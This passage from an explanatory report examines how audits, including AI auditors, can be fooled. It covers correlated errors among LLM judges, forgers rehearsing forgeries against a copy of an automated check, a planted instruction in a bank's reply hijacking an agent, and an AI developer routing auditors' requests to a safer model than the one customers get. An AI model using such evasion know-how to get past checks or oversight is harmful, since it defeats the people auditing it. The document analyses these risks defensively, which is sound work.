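Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability after seeing new evidence. To find the chance that a bank balance is fictitious, take the chance before seeing the evidence and multiply it by how often a fictitious balance would produce that evidence. Then divide by how often the evidence turns up overall, from fictitious and genuine balances together. With F for fictitious, G for genuine and E for the evidence, the formula is:

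P(F given E) = P(E given F) × P(F) ÷ [P(E given F) × P(F) + P(E given G) × P(G)]

Suppose an auditor starts with a 2 per cent chance that a balance is fictitious. Forged papers pass inspection with probability 0.9, and genuine papers always pass. If the papers pass, the formula puts the chance that the balance is fictitious at 0.9 × 0.02 ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.98), which is 0.018 ÷ 0.998, or 1.8 per cent. Counting 10,000 such balances gives the same answer. Forged papers pass for 180 of the 200 fictitious balances, and genuine papers pass for the other 9,800, so 180 of the 9,980 balances that pass are fictitious.

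The auditor now asks for nine more documents, and the same forger produces them with the same software and skill. If the ten pass or fail together, all ten still pass 90 per cent of the time, and the chance of a fictitious balance stays at 1.8 per cent. An auditor who treated them as ten independent tests would raise 0.9 to the tenth power, get 0.35, and wrongly conclude that the chance had fallen to 0.7 per cent.

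Suppose the auditor instead gets one confirmation of a kind that a fraudster can fake only 5 per cent of the time. Of the 200 fictitious balances, 10 would produce it, so the chance that a confirmed balance is fictitious falls to 10 in 9,810, or 0.1 per cent.

| Evidence | How often a fictitious balance produces it | Chance of a fictitious balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One passing document | 90% | 1.8% |
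| Ten documents that pass or fail together | 90% | 1.8% |
| The same ten, wrongly treated as independent | 35% | 0.7% |
| One confirmation that is hard to fake | 5% | 0.1% |

Even if the documents really were independent, the auditor would need 29 of them to do better than the one confirmation.

The starting chance also matters. If a whistleblower's allegation raises it to 20 per cent, one passing document lowers it only to 18 per cent, while the confirmation lowers it to about 1.2 per cent. But an allegation like the one EY received from India may also give reason to suspect collusion. If collusion let the fraudster get a false confirmation half the time, the chance would still be 11 per cent after the confirmation arrived.

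### Whether models count copies as separate evidence

Most evidence falls between ten copies and ten independent tests. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated exact values for a simple case in which one source issues three reports that agree. If the reports err independently, so that the correlation between their errors is 0, they are worth three single reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.7, and at 0.6 they are worth 1.3. Exact copies, whose errors always coincide (a correlation of 1), are worth one.

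An AI auditor that overvalues copies is easy to mislead, because copies are so easy to make. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested this in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* with 80 false claims about invented people, so that the models could rely only on the news reports they were given. The table shows how often each model accepted the false claims.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
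|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 are small models, and all four models are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of them, was barely swayed by identical copies of a report and rejected the claims once it was clear that they had one source. But it accepted every false claim when the three reports used different wording, although nothing showed that anyone had gathered the information separately. A forger with a language model can vary the wording of three supporting letters in seconds.

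Newer models can recognise that two documents share a source and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on medical papers, some of which reported on the same clinical trial. When asked directly which of two papers came from a separate trial, the model was right ten times out of ten on each of three topics. But when it weighed the evidence for a claim, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five. On two further topics, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four times in five to none. The tests covered only a few topics, but the same error would be serious in an audit, where a ledger, a reconciliation and a management letter may all derive from one false entry.

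Models also differ in how much the independence of evidence affects their choices. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing whether the evidence was independent shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55. The same change shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than one point, although GPT-6 Sol was the model that always followed the source with the better track record.

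The obvious remedy, telling the model to count each source once, can discard good evidence. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed such an instruction perfectly, but when the reports from each source erred independently, following it moved both models further from the correct probability. An AI auditor therefore needs to know how the documents depend on one another, and it may not be able to tell this from their text.

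### Reviewers with the same blind spots

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. If three reviewers each miss 20 per cent of forgeries and their errors are independent, all three miss a given forgery 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a shared blind spot makes them miss the same forgeries, the rate stays at 20 per cent, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first missed.

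These figures apply if one reviewer's objection is enough to stop a document, but that rule also stops more genuine documents. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5 per cent of genuine documents, three independent reviewers would together stop 14 per cent of them. Requiring a majority to object reduces these false alarms but lets more forgeries through.

Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choice would give 33 per cent. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per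 cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Researchers often express the effect of shared errors as the number of independent reviewers a panel is equivalent to. A common approximation for k reviewers with average error correlation r is k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, independent reviewers. When one of them was wrong, another was wrong 64 per cent of the time, nearly eight times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

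*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured larger panels on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another.

| Panel | Worth in independent reviewers |
|---|---|
| Three leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small ones (Hossain and colleagues) | 3.8 |
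| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 2.2 |
| 32 models (Li and colleagues) | about 2 |

When Kohli's nine models were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 per cent for independent voters of the same ability.

None of these studies involved forged documents, so the figures may differ in an audit. In the example above, a correlation of 0.56 would mean that two reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of forgeries would both miss the same 13 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if their errors were independent.

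People seem to be more independent of one another than models are. Kohli puts the equivalent figure for human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same kinds of question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. But members of an audit team are likely to be less independent than separate annotators or forecasters, because they have similar training, hear the same explanation from the client and face the same deadline.

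A firm can make its panel more varied. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models share few errors with small ones, which explains the second row of the table. But the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate on the main test than that of the three leading models (91.5 against 93.3 per cent). Li and colleagues got better results with panels of five or seven, where replacing one or two strong but redundant models with weaker ones raised both variety and accuracy. Even so, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a quite different kind of AI judge.

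Showing one model's answer to another can make shared errors worse. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that models accept a wrong answer more readily when they were already likely to make that mistake. A second AI reviewer should therefore reach its own conclusion before seeing the first reviewer's answer.

### Rehearsal against a copy of the auditor

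A forger can't easily practise on a human auditor, because a rejected document leads to questions. Software may allow any number of private attempts.

Suppose a check catches 80 per cent of forgeries. A forger makes ten variants of a bank statement, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of passing, and runs them through a copy of the check. The probability that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or 0.11, so the probability that at least one passes is 0.89. The forger submits one that passed, and the auditor never sees the others. If the chance of fraud was 2 per cent before the check, a pass lowers it to 0.4 per cent when the forger had one attempt, but only to 1.8 per cent when the forger had ten.

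Improving the check helps, but the forger can respond with more attempts. If the check catches 99 per cent of forgeries, the chance that at least one gets through is about 10 per cent with ten variants and 63 per cent with a hundred. At about one US cent per AI edit, a hundred variants cost about a dollar.

The variants have to be independent. If all ten share a flaw that the check detects, ten attempts are no better than one, so a forger gains more by changing the method. A program used by Metales and colleagues matched 92 per cent of 200 lightly edited news articles to their originals, but matched none of the same articles after a language model had reworded them. A forger with a copy of that program could discover in two attempts that rewording works.

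To rehearse, a forger needs access to the auditor's system or a similar one, and some sign of whether each attempt passed. A forger can download an open model or buy the same commercial tool that a small audit firm uses. Some compliance platforms also tell customers whether their evidence looks sufficient, and a dishonest company could use the feedback that helps honest ones find gaps to hide its own. Rehearsing against a different model may also work, because models share errors. If forgeries behaved like the answers that Hossain and colleagues tested, one that fooled a public model would fool another leading model more than half the time, though nobody appears to have tested this with audit documents.

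Hidden checks limit what a forger can learn. If the auditor adds an independent check that the forger cannot test and that catches half of forgeries, the forger's chance of success after ten rehearsals falls from 89 to 45 per cent. The auditor can also change the checks between audits, or wait until the documents arrive before deciding which further records to request. Auditing standards already call for some procedures to be unpredictable, because employees who know the routine can work around it.

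Audit checks tend not to stay secret, though. Audit staff take jobs with clients, and each year's audit gives the company another look at what the auditor asks for. An honest company also needs to know why the auditor rejected its document. Audit firms can at least record every submission, so that a clean statement after nine rejected versions is treated as the tenth attempt.

### When everything agrees

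Agreement can be a warning sign. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) used Bayes' rule to show how more supporting evidence can lower confidence in a conclusion. In one of their examples, a police line-up, each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They also assume a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not.

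Starting from even odds, three witnesses who all pick the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94 per cent. The probability then falls as more witnesses agree, reaching about 59 per cent with ten. Even if the suspect is guilty, ten witnesses would all pick him in only about one in 700 fair line-ups, compared with about one in three biased ones. Ten unanimous identifications therefore suggest that the line-up was biased, and identifications from a biased line-up are not evidence of guilt.

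A statistics blog post, *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, objects that the paper has no data from real line-ups and that its conclusion seems to depend on assuming independence. This is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, because if honest witnesses tend to notice the same features, unanimity is more common in a fair line-up and less suspicious.

The argument also works only where honest evidence normally varies. Genuine bank statements should agree with the ledger, so ten matching statements are not suspicious. Customers' replies about what they owe sometimes differ from the ledger, because payments are still in transit or people dispute invoices. Suppose an honest customer's reply matches the ledger exactly 95 per cent of the time, and a fraudster who controls the replies makes them all match. Fifty honest replies would all match only 7.7 per cent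 of the time. If the chance of such a fraud was 2 per cent beforehand, fifty matching replies raise it to 21 per cent. Compliance records should vary too, so it was odd that none of Delve's 259 leaked Type 2 drafts recorded a customer leaving.

Gunn and colleagues propose an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one, so a result can be too consistent to accept. In an audit, crossing the upper limit would only be a reason to find out who sent the replies, since 21 per cent is far from proof. A forger who knows about the limit can add a few harmless discrepancies, so normal-looking variation doesn't prove honesty either.

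Gunn and colleagues also show that repetition cannot remove a fault in the test itself. Repeatedly running a program that tests whether a number is prime makes a mistake less likely, unless a memory error has corrupted the program. Confirmations have the same limitation. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the fraudster controls the address, writing to it ten times does not reduce that chance. Peregrine's auditors faced this problem for nearly twenty years.

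### What reading everything adds

So far the arithmetic has mostly favoured the forger. An AI auditor's main advantage is that it can read every record.

Suppose a company has 100,000 sales invoices, of which 100 are fake, and a person examines a random sample of 60. The sample has about a 6 per cent chance of including a fake. If the person recognises half of the fakes they see, their chance of finding one is about 3 per cent. An AI auditor reads all 100,000 invoices but recognises only one in ten fakes. If its errors are independent, it is almost certain to catch at least one. If the fakes all come from one template and pass or fail together, its chance of catching any is 10 per cent, which is still about three times the person's.

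This advantage is worth little if nobody can follow up the results. If the AI auditor wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine invoices, it raises 999 false alarms while catching an average of 10 fake ones. A stricter test, such as matching each invoice to a delivery and a payment, would leave fewer flags to investigate. Ordinary software can already do this matching for tidy data, and language models extend it to contracts, emails and scanned letters.

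Full coverage also makes a forger's job harder, because every detail has to fit. Suppose a set of forged documents contains 30 names, dates and account numbers that should agree with other records, and the forger gets each one right 98 per cent of the time. A person who compares five of them has a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake, while software that compares all 30 has a 45 per cent chance. Such software could also have caught the mismatches between files that the loan reviewers missed. A forger can run the same comparison before submitting the documents, but only against records they can see.

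Language models also do much better when they have something to compare with. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), AI judges with the source document had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.775, compared with at most 0.587 for judges without it (guessing scores 0.5).

A program that checks for exact matches is as reliable on the last file as on the first. Language models are less consistent, and those that Cloudflare tested missed most of the malicious code in the largest files. It is therefore safer to have a language model extract the account numbers and a simple program compare them.

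Reading every record helps least when there are so few that a human auditor reads them all too. Most of the largest frauds described earlier were like this, involving a few very large balances.

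## Confirming facts at the source: which audit practices carry over to AI

When a fraud involves a few very large balances, it is practical for the auditor to ask whoever holds the money about each one. US auditors have had a rule about confirming debts with customers since 1939. In the release that adopted the current rules, the PCAOB (2023) traces it to McKesson & Robbins, a company that reported false inventory and false customer debts. Its auditors missed both because they carried out other checks but did not seek confirmations.

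The PCAOB's *AS 2310* sets the current rules for financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. Software could carry out most of the steps, but some depend on a third party's cooperation or on a person with the authority to insist.

### The procedure in AS 2310

The outside auditor selects the items to confirm, sends the requests and receives the replies. The company's internal auditors may help with other work but not with these three tasks. Many internal auditors objected that this restriction cast doubt on their objectivity. The PCAOB replied that it did not intend that, but that the outside auditor had to control the exchange.

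The auditor must address the confirmation request properly, send it to someone who knows the facts, and consider anything known about that person's motives. It also matters who supplied the information. For example, if management says a customer never answers such requests, this may be true, or management may not want the request sent.

A request can state the figure and ask the respondent to agree, or it can leave a blank. A blank form gives better evidence because the respondent has to look up the figure, but fewer people reply because it takes more effort. A blank form also offers no protection against an impostor like Peregrine's founder, who knew which figure to fill in.

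AS 2310 lists three signs that someone may have intercepted a reply: it comes from an address other than the one the auditor wrote to, it does not identify the respondent, or nothing in it links it to the original request. An answer given only by telephone does not count as a reply. If the bank sends its answer to the company, the auditor must ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor.

The auditor also has to explain any differences. In the PCAOB's example, a customer confirms only $18,000 of a $20,000 invoice because it overpaid a different invoice by $2,000 and counted the extra towards this one. The auditor establishes this by checking the customer's orders and payments as well as the company's own invoices.

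If a confirmation request gets no reply, the auditor follows up, and if that fails, turns to other evidence, such as shipping documents or later payments from the customer. Some requests, called negative confirmations, ask for a reply only if the respondent disagrees. Silence may mean that the respondent agrees or that nobody opened the letter, so auditors can no longer rely on these requests alone.

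If cash is a significant account, the auditor must now either obtain confirmation from third parties that hold the company's cash or access their records directly, which the previous standard did not require. The auditor need not check every bank account, but the selection must reflect how the company manages its money. The auditor should also consider asking the same source about loans and guarantees. Auditors may skip confirming customers' debts if experience shows that doing so isn't feasible, but there is no such exception for cash.

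The rule covers any third party that holds cash, which could include a trustee like Wirecard's. A letter from the trustee might therefore satisfy the rule, unless the auditor doubted his motives and so wrote to the bank as well.

### Where confirmations go wrong

PCAOB inspectors have found that some auditors, at both large and small firms, let company staff help send or receive confirmations, did too little when no reply came, or did not check where electronic replies came from. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has also brought cases over badly designed requests, but more often it has alleged that auditors failed to question a doubtful reply or to do further work. In one 2020 case, auditors had not properly evaluated replies about the cash of a Mexican homebuilder that turned out to be running a multibillion-dollar fraud.

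Inspectors and prosecutors choose their cases, so these findings don't show how often confirmations fail. The PCAOB found little research on the question. The findings do suggest where automation would help. A program can compare every reply's address with the one on the request, send reminders on time and keep company staff out of the exchange. Large firms already use software to prepare, send and track requests, and some use it to reconcile the replies.

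Most of the SEC's cases arose from failures at steps that are harder to automate, because someone has to decide that a reply is inadequate and then follow up, even when that is inconvenient. The models Huang and colleagues tested did not always leave an item open when evidence was missing.

### Intermediaries and direct access

Most financial institutions now answer auditors only through an electronic service of their choice. AS 2310 allows auditors to use such a service if they understand how it prevents interception and alteration, establish that these controls work, and check that the company being audited cannot override them, as it might if it owned part of the service. If the company can override them, the auditor must get the evidence another way. If a control has failed, the auditor may be able to compensate, for instance by examining computer logs for unauthorised access.

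Auditors often rely on a SOC report to show that an intermediary's controls work. The report is only as reliable as the testing behind it, as the Delve allegations illustrate. PCAOB staff have also seen auditors evaluate these reports poorly or overlook the period a report covered. Even a secure intermediary can deliver messages to the wrong person, so if it doesn't verify respondents' addresses, the auditor has to.

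Direct access to records avoids the exchange of letters. The PCAOB's example is read-only access to a bank's website, using credentials the bank gave the auditor. The board considers this at least as persuasive as a confirmation because the auditor sees the record first-hand.

The value of the evidence is less clear if the company supplies the login. In February 2025, the AICPA, which sets the standards for audits of private US companies, proposed counting access as a confirmation if the bank gives it to the auditor, but not if management does. Under the draft, the auditor could still use access from management as alternative evidence after considering its reliability. The accounting firm RSM (2025) agreed with this distinction in its comments on the draft.

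NASBA (2025), which represents the state boards that regulate US accountants, questioned the rule, arguing that an auditor who logs in with management's credentials still sees the bank's own system, which seems as persuasive as a signed letter. It wanted evidence from inspections that fake websites and logins were a widespread problem. The accountant Svetlana Gadzhieva, writing in the professional magazine CalCPA (2026), gives the case for the rule, which is that an auditor using a client's login cannot be sure that the site is genuine, that the data is unaltered or that every account is visible. She calls imitation bank portals a documented threat but doesn't cite an example.

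NASBA is right that nobody has shown how common fake portals are, and an auditor can largely avoid them by finding the bank's website independently. The stronger objection to using a client's login is that a company's administrator can often choose which accounts each user sees. Even on the genuine site, the login is good evidence that a visible account exists but doesn't reliably show that there are no others. The login may also permit payments. This is a further reason for an AI agent to refuse it, because payment access would be dangerous if an embedded instruction took control of the agent.

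The AICPA (2026) published the final standard, SAS 150, in July 2026. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA updates audit standards related to external confirmations*, the standard requires auditors to confirm cash held by third parties unless certain conditions exist, and it recognises direct access. It takes effect for periods ending on or after 15 December 2028.

The international standard on confirmations, ISA 505, is further behind. The IAASB (2026) discussed a first full draft in September 2026 and scheduled a December review of the version for public comment. If the board approves that version, consultation will open in February 2027. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) targets the first quarter of 2028 for the final text.

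### An AI agent checks a bank balance

The manufacturer in the earlier example reports €40 million in a bank account at 31 December. Suppose an audit firm has an AI agent check that balance. The agent can read the audit file, search public registers, send requests from the firm's own system and read bank records. It cannot move money or mark the balance as verified. The procedure below applies the rules above and the lessons of the earlier frauds, but nobody has tested it.

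| What the agent does | What the company could influence | What blocks that |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the accounts to confirm, using the ledger, last year's file and bank details on payments | It can leave an account off its list | A request that the bank report every account, loan and pledge |
| Finds the bank in the banking supervisor's register and gets contact details from there or the bank's official site | It can put a false address in statements and contracts | Software that rejects contact details from the company's files |
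| Sends a blank form with a unique reference number | It can intercept the form or refuse to let the bank answer | A channel closed to company staff, and a person who handles refusals |
| Checks the reply's sender, reference number and figures | It can send a false reply or plant an instruction in it | Exact comparison by an ordinary program, and a reading model with no power to act |
| Reads the balance through a second channel | It can hide accounts from a login it supplies | A login that the bank issues to the auditor |
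| Traces payments into and out of the account | It can borrow money briefly or move it in a circle | Records from before and after the payment, including the other bank's |
| Refers anything unresolved to a named person | It can offer excuses or press that person to accept them | A record of every open question, and a second person who must agree to close it |

The contact details matter most, because every later step depends on them. A supervisor's register shows that a bank of that name holds a licence, but it may not list the department that answers auditors. In that case, the agent has to use the register to find the bank's website, or use an intermediary that has verified the respondent. If the company's papers give a different address, the agent should report the difference and use the address obtained independently.

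Banks owe their customers confidentiality, so neither the agent nor the audit firm can normally get an answer from the bank unless the company authorises it. A company with something to hide may delay authorisation until just before the audit deadline. The firm can ask for authorisation when it accepts the audit, months before the year end, so that a later withdrawal stands out.

The second channel must not depend on the first. A second email to the same domain adds little, because whoever controls the domain can answer both. Direct access is better, but if the bank doesn't offer it, a person can telephone the bank's main number, taken from the register, and ask whether the named official sent the reply. The call cannot replace the written confirmation, but it can expose an impostor. An incoming call from someone claiming to be the bank is much weaker evidence, because a forger can make one.

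Tracing payments takes the most work of any step, so the firm might save it for large balances or doubtful holders. The agent could pick the three largest receipts of December from the bank's record and match each to a customer, a delivery and, where possible, the paying bank's record. As a live test, the audit partner could ask the company to transfer €10 million to an account the auditor can already read at another bank. Even if the money arrives, the other €30 million still needs evidence, and the agent has to check where the €10 million came from.

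The firm should write the conditions for escalation into ordinary software. These conditions might include a refusal to authorise the bank to reply, no reply within ten working days, any unexplained difference, or a holder that is not a licensed bank. A language model can summarise the problem and suggest what to do next. If it could also decide whether a condition applied, a persuasive explanation from the treasurer might be enough to prevent escalation.

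Both channels can still lead to the same false record if a senior banker has entered a fictitious deposit in the bank's system. Only the payment test is likely to reveal that fraud.

### Cost, delay, silence and collusion

The PCAOB expected AS 2310 to cost relatively little, partly because some firms already did what it requires. Its analysis was largely qualitative, so the cost is uncertain. An AI agent can send confirmation requests with little effort, but answering them still takes work. If every audit firm's agents wrote to every customer about every invoice, the customers would probably stop replying, so confirmations are better reserved for large or doubtful items.

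Delay is a weaker objection to outside confirmation than it used to be, at least for banks. Gadzhieva puts the usual response time at two to three weeks by post and 24 to 72 hours through electronic platforms. A small overseas customer that doesn't use a platform may still take weeks, and its reply is harder to authenticate.

Unanswered requests are a more serious problem. The PCAOB notes that response rates are low in healthcare and utilities, and that some large retailers and defence contractors refuse to answer as a matter of policy. Many companies tell customers to ignore unexpected messages about their accounts because criminals send similar ones. An email from an unfamiliar AI agent asking for financial details will look like a scam, so a recognised intermediary may get more replies.

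When customers do not answer, the auditor may use outside documents that the company holds, such as purchase orders, but the company could have forged them. The PCAOB does not let the auditor rely solely on automated matching of the company's own records of sales, debts and cash. Software can match millions of these entries, but all three sets of records come from the company.

The bank's record is often a better substitute. If a customer owed €2 million in December and paid in February, an auditor with direct access to the account can see the payment and usually the payer, without a reply from the customer. This doesn't help with unpaid debts. Wirecard's partners supposedly kept most of what they owed as security, so there were few payments to trace.

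Sending a confirmation request to the right address does not protect against collusion. PCAOB staff guidance from 2011 warns that people at a firm may give in to pressure if the audited company is its only customer or a major one. An AI agent that finds such a tie could suggest asking a different person or institution.

AS 2310 also advises auditors to consider confirming the terms of unusual deals, including whether there are secret side agreements. Such a request might deter someone who had not fully understood what they were signing. But the salespeople who vouched for false rebates at U.S. Foodservice could have denied the side letters too.

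### Other audit practices

Random selection carries over well. If 20 of a company's 200 customers are fictitious and the auditor writes to 30 chosen at random, there is about a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the 30 is fictitious. If the company learns beforehand which customers were chosen, it can prepare false replies for only the fictitious ones among them. Otherwise it has to be ready to answer for all 20.

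A random number generator should select the customers, after the company has handed over its final customer list. Language models asked to choose at random tend to favour certain answers, and a company with a copy of the model could learn which ones. But random selection can't correct an incomplete list, so it won't find hidden debts.

Segregation of duties means dividing a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal a fraud. An AI system can do the same by giving its components different permissions. For example, one component finds the bank's address, another reads the reply, and neither can change the other's records or close the item. An instruction hidden in the reply then cannot change the address or approve the balance.

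Among people, segregation of duties also works because a dishonest employee has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt. Two copies of one model don't provide this protection because they share the same blind spots, so it has to come from their permissions or from a different kind of check.

Auditor rotation carries over to AI only in part. US rules require the partner in charge of a listed company's audit to step down after five years, and EU rules generally require such companies to change audit firms after ten, with some extensions. One aim is to keep auditors from growing too close to management. A model doesn't form friendships with managers, but it may work from last year's notes, including the excuses accepted then. The company also has time to learn what the system misses.

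Changing the model and some of the tests would make that knowledge less useful, but changing the audit firm might not if both firms buy the same software. Rotation may also lose information, such as why last year's auditor distrusted a particular supplier. The firm can keep the evidence and open questions on file and let the new system draw its own conclusions from them.

A surprise visit depends on someone's right to enter and ability to look around. An AI agent with standing access to digital records can do something similar every day. It could read a company's bank balance on a random date in August, when the company may not have borrowed money to raise the balance as it might at year-end. For a compliance review, it could read the login system's settings at an unannounced time, which is harder to prepare for than a request for a screenshot. But the company runs that system, so the reading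 is less independent than one from a bank.

The agent can choose which warehouse to inspect and when, but a person has to go there. Remote video is a partial substitute. Software can count pallets in a picture, perhaps more accurately than a tired person. But if a company employee holds the camera, the auditor cannot be sure which warehouse it shows or whether the boxes are empty. An auditor on site can open a box, walk behind the front row and question the forklift driver. Robots or sensors could do some of this if the auditor owned them and the company could not tamper with them.

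The law gives some audit powers to people and firms. In the United Kingdom, an auditor has a right of access to the company's books and can require its staff to explain them, and anyone who knowingly gives the auditor a materially false answer commits a crime. An AI agent has no such rights of its own and can only act for an auditor who has them. A treasurer who would hesitate to lie to that auditor may be less hesitant to lie to a chatbot. The audit firm can reduce this risk by stating that the agent asks on the auditor's behalf and by having a named person sign the important answers.

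Liability is also hard to apply to AI. An auditor who signs a false opinion can lose their licence and income, which gives them a reason to resist pressure from a client, but an AI system has no licence or income to lose. The firm remains liable, so the threat of punishment has to influence the people who design the system, set its limits and sign the opinion. If they are judged mainly on how quickly the system closes items, liability for a rare fraud may have little effect on how they set it up.

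### Checking the model that an AI developer actually runs

Audits of AI developers raise a similar problem. A developer may report that its model refused 99 per cent of dangerous requests in a safety test. Even if every number is correct, the evidence still comes from the developer, which chose the model, the test and the results to publish. An auditor can run the test independently, but must also confirm that the model tested is the one people use.

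The model that is tested and the model that is released can differ without any forgery. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked near the top of LMArena, a website where users vote on models' answers. The version that Meta had released for download later ranked much lower. Meta had mentioned in its announcement that the version on LMArena was experimental, but LMArena said the company should have made this clearer.

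One check is to compare the audited model's answers with those of the public service. Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this in *Model Equality Testing* (2025) for 31 commercial services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models. They gave the same prompts to each service and to the version Meta had published, sampled many answers, and tested whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. The answers differed measurably for 11 services. Providers often compress models to save money, so a difference need not mean dishonesty, but a safety result for the original may not hold for the compressed version.

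The comparison has to use ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't connect with the auditor. A developer that recognises the auditor's requests can send them to a safer model than the one other customers get, much as the wrong person can answer an intercepted confirmation request. Cai, Shi and colleagues showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based only on a service's text answers have difficulty detecting when a provider substitutes another model for just some requests. They recommend secure hardware that can attest to which model is running.

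Developers also change their models, safety filters and hidden instructions after release. A match in March may not hold in June, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison at unannounced times. The auditor can't use customer accounts to check models that a developer uses only internally, and needs access inside the company to check those.

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for frontier AI audits. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification meant to withstand deliberate deception by the developer. They treat the highest levels as a goal that still requires technical progress.

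This is difficult partly because an AI developer has no equivalent of the manufacturer's bank. The developer holds the model, runs the service and keeps the logs, so a login it issues to the auditor resembles one supplied by the audited party. If a separate cloud company runs the computers, it may be able to confirm which customer used them and when, but it would not normally know which model was answering.

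## Signed records and provenance, and what they cannot prove

Asking the bank works only if the bank answers, and every question takes up its time. A bank can instead issue each statement in a form that anyone who later receives the file can check within a second. Provenance is a checkable record of who issued a document and whether it has changed since.

### A digital signature on a bank statement

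A bank that signs its statements digitally has two very large, linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. Suppose it issues a PDF statement showing €10 million. Its software runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. It then uses the private key to calculate a signature from the hash, and attaches the signature to the file.

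RSA, a common signature method, works the same way with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is 55 and 3, the private key is 27, and the statement's hash is 12. The bank raises 12 to the power of 27, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 23, as the signature. The auditor's software raises 23 to the power of 3, which gives 12,167, and divides by 55. The remainder is 12, which matches the hash the software calculates from the file, so the signature is valid.

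If the company changes the 1 in €10 million to a 4, the hash changes, say to 31. The old signature still gives 12, so verification fails. To sign the altered file, the company would need the private key. Anyone can work out the private key in this example, 27, from the factors of 55, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, and nobody has publicly factored a properly made number of that size.

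The auditor must not take the public key from the company. A dishonest company could create its own key pair, sign a forged statement and hand over the matching public key, and verification would succeed. Peregrine's auditors made the equivalent mistake by taking the bank's address from a forged statement. The auditor can instead get the key from the bank's official website, found through the banking supervisor's register. More often, the software relies on a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to a named organisation. The auditor then has to trust the authority, for example because it is on the EU's published lists of approved providers. The software should also check that the authority has not revoked the certificate, and that the signature covers the whole file, because people can add content to a signed PDF.

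A picture of a stamp or signature does not offer this protection. In their review of image generators, Wu and colleagues describe Chinese press reports from April 2026 about forged company notices, including a false statement that a company had dissolved. They advise against trusting a seal or reference number in an image.

Printing and scanning a signed statement removes the digital signature, so the auditor has to ask for the original file. A missing signature is a strong warning if the bank signs every statement, but means little if it signs only some.

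### Content credentials

Content credentials add a signed record of a file's history. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the specification. A camera or editing program attaches a signed list of statements, called a manifest, about where the file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. The manifest is cryptographically tied to the file, so changing the file afterward should make verification fail.

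Auditors could use these credentials for photographs, such as pictures of stock in a distant warehouse. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Leica released the first consumer camera that attaches them in October 2023, and Adobe's Creative Cloud and some image generators now attach them too. But their use is voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads remove them. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), adds that text can carry credentials only in formats that hold metadata, such as PDF and Office files.

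*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. The specification makes checking for revoked certificates optional.

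The researchers also replaced the timestamp on a signed image without being detected. In a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, they changed the location, which the camera had left outside the protected part of the file. An auditor who relies on a photograph of stock needs to know when and where it was taken.

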